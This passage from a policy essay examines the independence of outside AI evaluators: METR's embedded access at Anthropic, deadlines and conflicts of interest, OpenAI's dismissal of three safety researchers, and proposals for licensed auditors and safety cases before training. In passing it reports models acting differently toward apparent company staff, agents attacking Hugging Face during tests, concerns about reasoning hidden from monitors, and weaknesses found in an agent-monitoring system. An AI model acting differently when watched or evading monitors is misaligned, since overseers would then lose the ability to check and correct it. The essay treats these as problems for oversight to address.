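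Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

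Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they conceal. Other evaluators have fewer rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, started at that level. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

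These terms give METR much more managerial independence than it had in the July investigation, where OpenAI set the scope. But they exclude model architecture, which could matter. Some safety researchers fear that new architectures will let models reason for longer without writing down their steps, which would make misbehaviour harder to spot. METR would have to look for signs of such a change in a model's behaviour instead of examining its design.

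Closer contact with the company may also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Krywko quotes two sceptics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who also runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo still thinks auditors need access to employees more than to documents, so keeping them outside the company has drawbacks too.

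Working inside an AI company may also affect what evaluators see. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models changed their behaviour depending on who they appeared to be talking to, and tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who use employee accounts should probably also test a model as ordinary customers.

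### Who pays, and how much time evaluators get

METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR has acknowledged that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR is not completely independent financially, but it is more so than Boeing's representatives, whose salaries Boeing paid.

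Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models. Another part of Accenture sells services that help companies adopt Anthropic's products, and an unfavourable assessment could make those services harder to sell. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest.

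A developer can also limit a review by giving it too little time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

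Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses a short deadline may lose the work to one that accepts it, or the company may release the model without any outside test. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### A small field

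The evaluators and the companies also draw on the same small group of specialists. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

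Policy research has the same overlaps. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding to please a present or future employer, and people who have built advanced models are more likely to know how a test can go wrong.

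These ties make shared assumptions more likely, though, even among honest people. An evaluator trained at an AI company may accept that company's idea of what a dangerous ability looks like, much as the FAA and Boeing both accepted the four-second assumption about pilots. Hiring from hospitals, aviation or accounting would bring in people with other assumptions, but they would first have to learn how AI models work.

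### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said an internal investigation found that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them.

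Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a later statement in which OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking confidential information. They say they followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post). Wang said the company had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked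 it to remove the access, and she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong incentives to deny it. But a company that had found a real breach might also keep the details private.

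The dismissals could weaken outside reviews even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. An evaluator who can't speak freely with employees may never learn which records to request. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outsiders, so employees would know what they may say.

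OpenAI has continued to work with outside evaluators, and said in its statement on the dismissals that it was completing contracts with them. Later in October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new weaknesses. According to the Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

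### Licensed auditors and credit ratings

Some people want to replace these private arrangements with a market in licensed auditors. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, supports a plan in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that such a regulator would oversee, have proposed a similar system in which private regulators could also impose penalties.

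Supporters argue that this would separate technical findings from political decisions. Verifiers would also compete, which might encourage them to develop better tests than a government agency would.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the plan for independent AI audits with the credit rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies that lowered their standards kept their customers, and the penalties came years later and were too small to threaten their survival. The agencies had government certification too.

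If a developer can approach several auditors, an approval can be unreliable even when each auditor is fairly good. Suppose each auditor wrongly approves an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try five auditors and publish only the best result has a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model approved (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Auditors with similar methods would share more mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be above 10% unless they always agreed.

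Recording every application and refusal could prevent a builder from trying one body after another until one approves its system. The EU's AI Act does something like this for notified bodies. A builder must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and each body must inform the others when it refuses approval. But these rules don't stop a builder from applying first to a body with a reputation for leniency.

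Assigning auditors at random would deal with that too. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that supporters count on to improve the tests. He is right if auditors compete only for customers, but a regulator could instead assign more work to auditors that find more of the faults it has planted in test systems, so that they compete on skill. Auditors might then concentrate on the kinds of fault the regulator tends to plant, but this seems a smaller problem than competing to please the developer.

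Scholl also notes that customers may not demand strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, but the buyer of an AI system may bear little of the harm if the system helps someone attack a third party, and so may prefer a cheap, quick audit. The demand for rigour would then have to come from the government, or from insurers and courts that make companies pay for the harm.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody also sets standards, tells the right people about failures and requires repairs. The comparison with credit ratings gives good reason to doubt private audits when the developer selects the auditor, pays the fee and bears little of the loss from a mistake.

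### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to prepare a safety case before a frontier training run, which trains a new model at the limit of current ability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Existing checks mostly happen shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models was internal, so a check tied to its release would have come too late.

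A safety case for a training run has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. Some of its evidence must come from earlier models, but the new model may have abilities that they lacked. The case would be easier to support if it relied on safeguards that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as keeping test agents on computers with no route to the internet. The developer could also list measurements that would make it stop training if they differed too much from its predictions.

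Who reviews a safety case matters as much as what it contains. OpenAI's internal safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group, could examine a case without exposing trade secrets, but their approval alone would be self-certification. OpenAI also has to keep people who know how to make safety cases, and Wang, one of the dismissed researchers, had helped lead its safety case programme.

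Embedded evaluators would be better placed to review a safety case, and METR's three questions about evidence, reasoning and agreement would suit the task. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already provided some of the necessary access by letting METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, an evaluator can only advise the company unless a law or contract requires training to wait for the evaluator's approval.

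A government reviewer could decide whether a developer may start a run, but it would need enough specialists to question the developer's argument, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows how hard it is to keep such staff. The reviewer could ask embedded evaluators to examine the technical evidence and send their findings directly to the government, but still make the decision itself. The developer would still write the argument, but it could not start the run until the reviewer answered.
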